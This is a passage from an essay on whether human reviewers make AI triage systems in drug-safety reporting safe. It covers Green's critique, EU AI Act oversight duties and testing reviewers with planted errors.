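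Suppose case handlers working by hand miss 100 serious reports a month, and a new triage system would miss 200. The manager buys the system, assuming that reviewers will catch 70% of its misses and leave 60. They actually catch 30%, which leaves 140. The reviewers do catch 60 missed reports, but patients are worse off than before because the manager overestimated the catch rate and bought a system that should have failed its assessment.

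Once a system is in use, a reviewer who catches 30% of its mistakes is better than none, as long as the reviewer introduces fewer mistakes than he or she corrects. This does not address Green's objection to adopting the system in the first place.

The AI Act requires more than a person's signature. Overseers need training and authority, and the provider has to design the system so that they can intervene. These duties meet part of the criticism in Green's paper, which he last revised in 2022, before the EU adopted the act. But a provider can supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without anyone measuring whether reviewers catch errors.

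The studies of breast screening and the clinics in Nairobi give a stronger reason to doubt that human oversight generally fails. But the researchers measured how people performed with a particular system in a particular arrangement, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. He does not propose simply removing the reviewers.

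Green studied government agencies, but the public does not vote on a drug company's triage software, so an inspector would have to take on some of the public's role. EU medicines law also limits how far a company can shift legal blame to a case handler, because the company remains responsible for its reports whatever the handler approved. The company can still discipline a handler for missing one wrong label among hundreds while leaving the system and the workload unchanged. Gaube and colleagues' requirement that overseers have the time and power to act is a better test of whether such blame is fair.

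A company could apply Green's idea internally by using VITAL, the method described earlier for testing AI agents together with their human review. A regulator could also let a company count review as a safeguard only after the company had measured what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. None of the laws and guidance described above sets this condition.

Cost is a reasonable objection to testing reviewers with planted errors. Small companies may also process too few reports to measure precisely what share of errors their reviewers catch, and a regulator would have to set a minimum share without good evidence of what is achievable in drug safety. A company might also plant easy errors to pass. These are reasons to scale the test to the risk and have someone outside the department choose the errors, but a company that cannot afford to test its reviewers has little basis for claiming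 that they make a risky system safe.

A change of use would also require new proof. Reviewers who catch 70% of the mistakes in doctors' English reports may catch far fewer in patients' Spanish chats. If they do not read Spanish and rely on a machine translation that leaves out the night in hospital, they cannot tell that the label is wrong.
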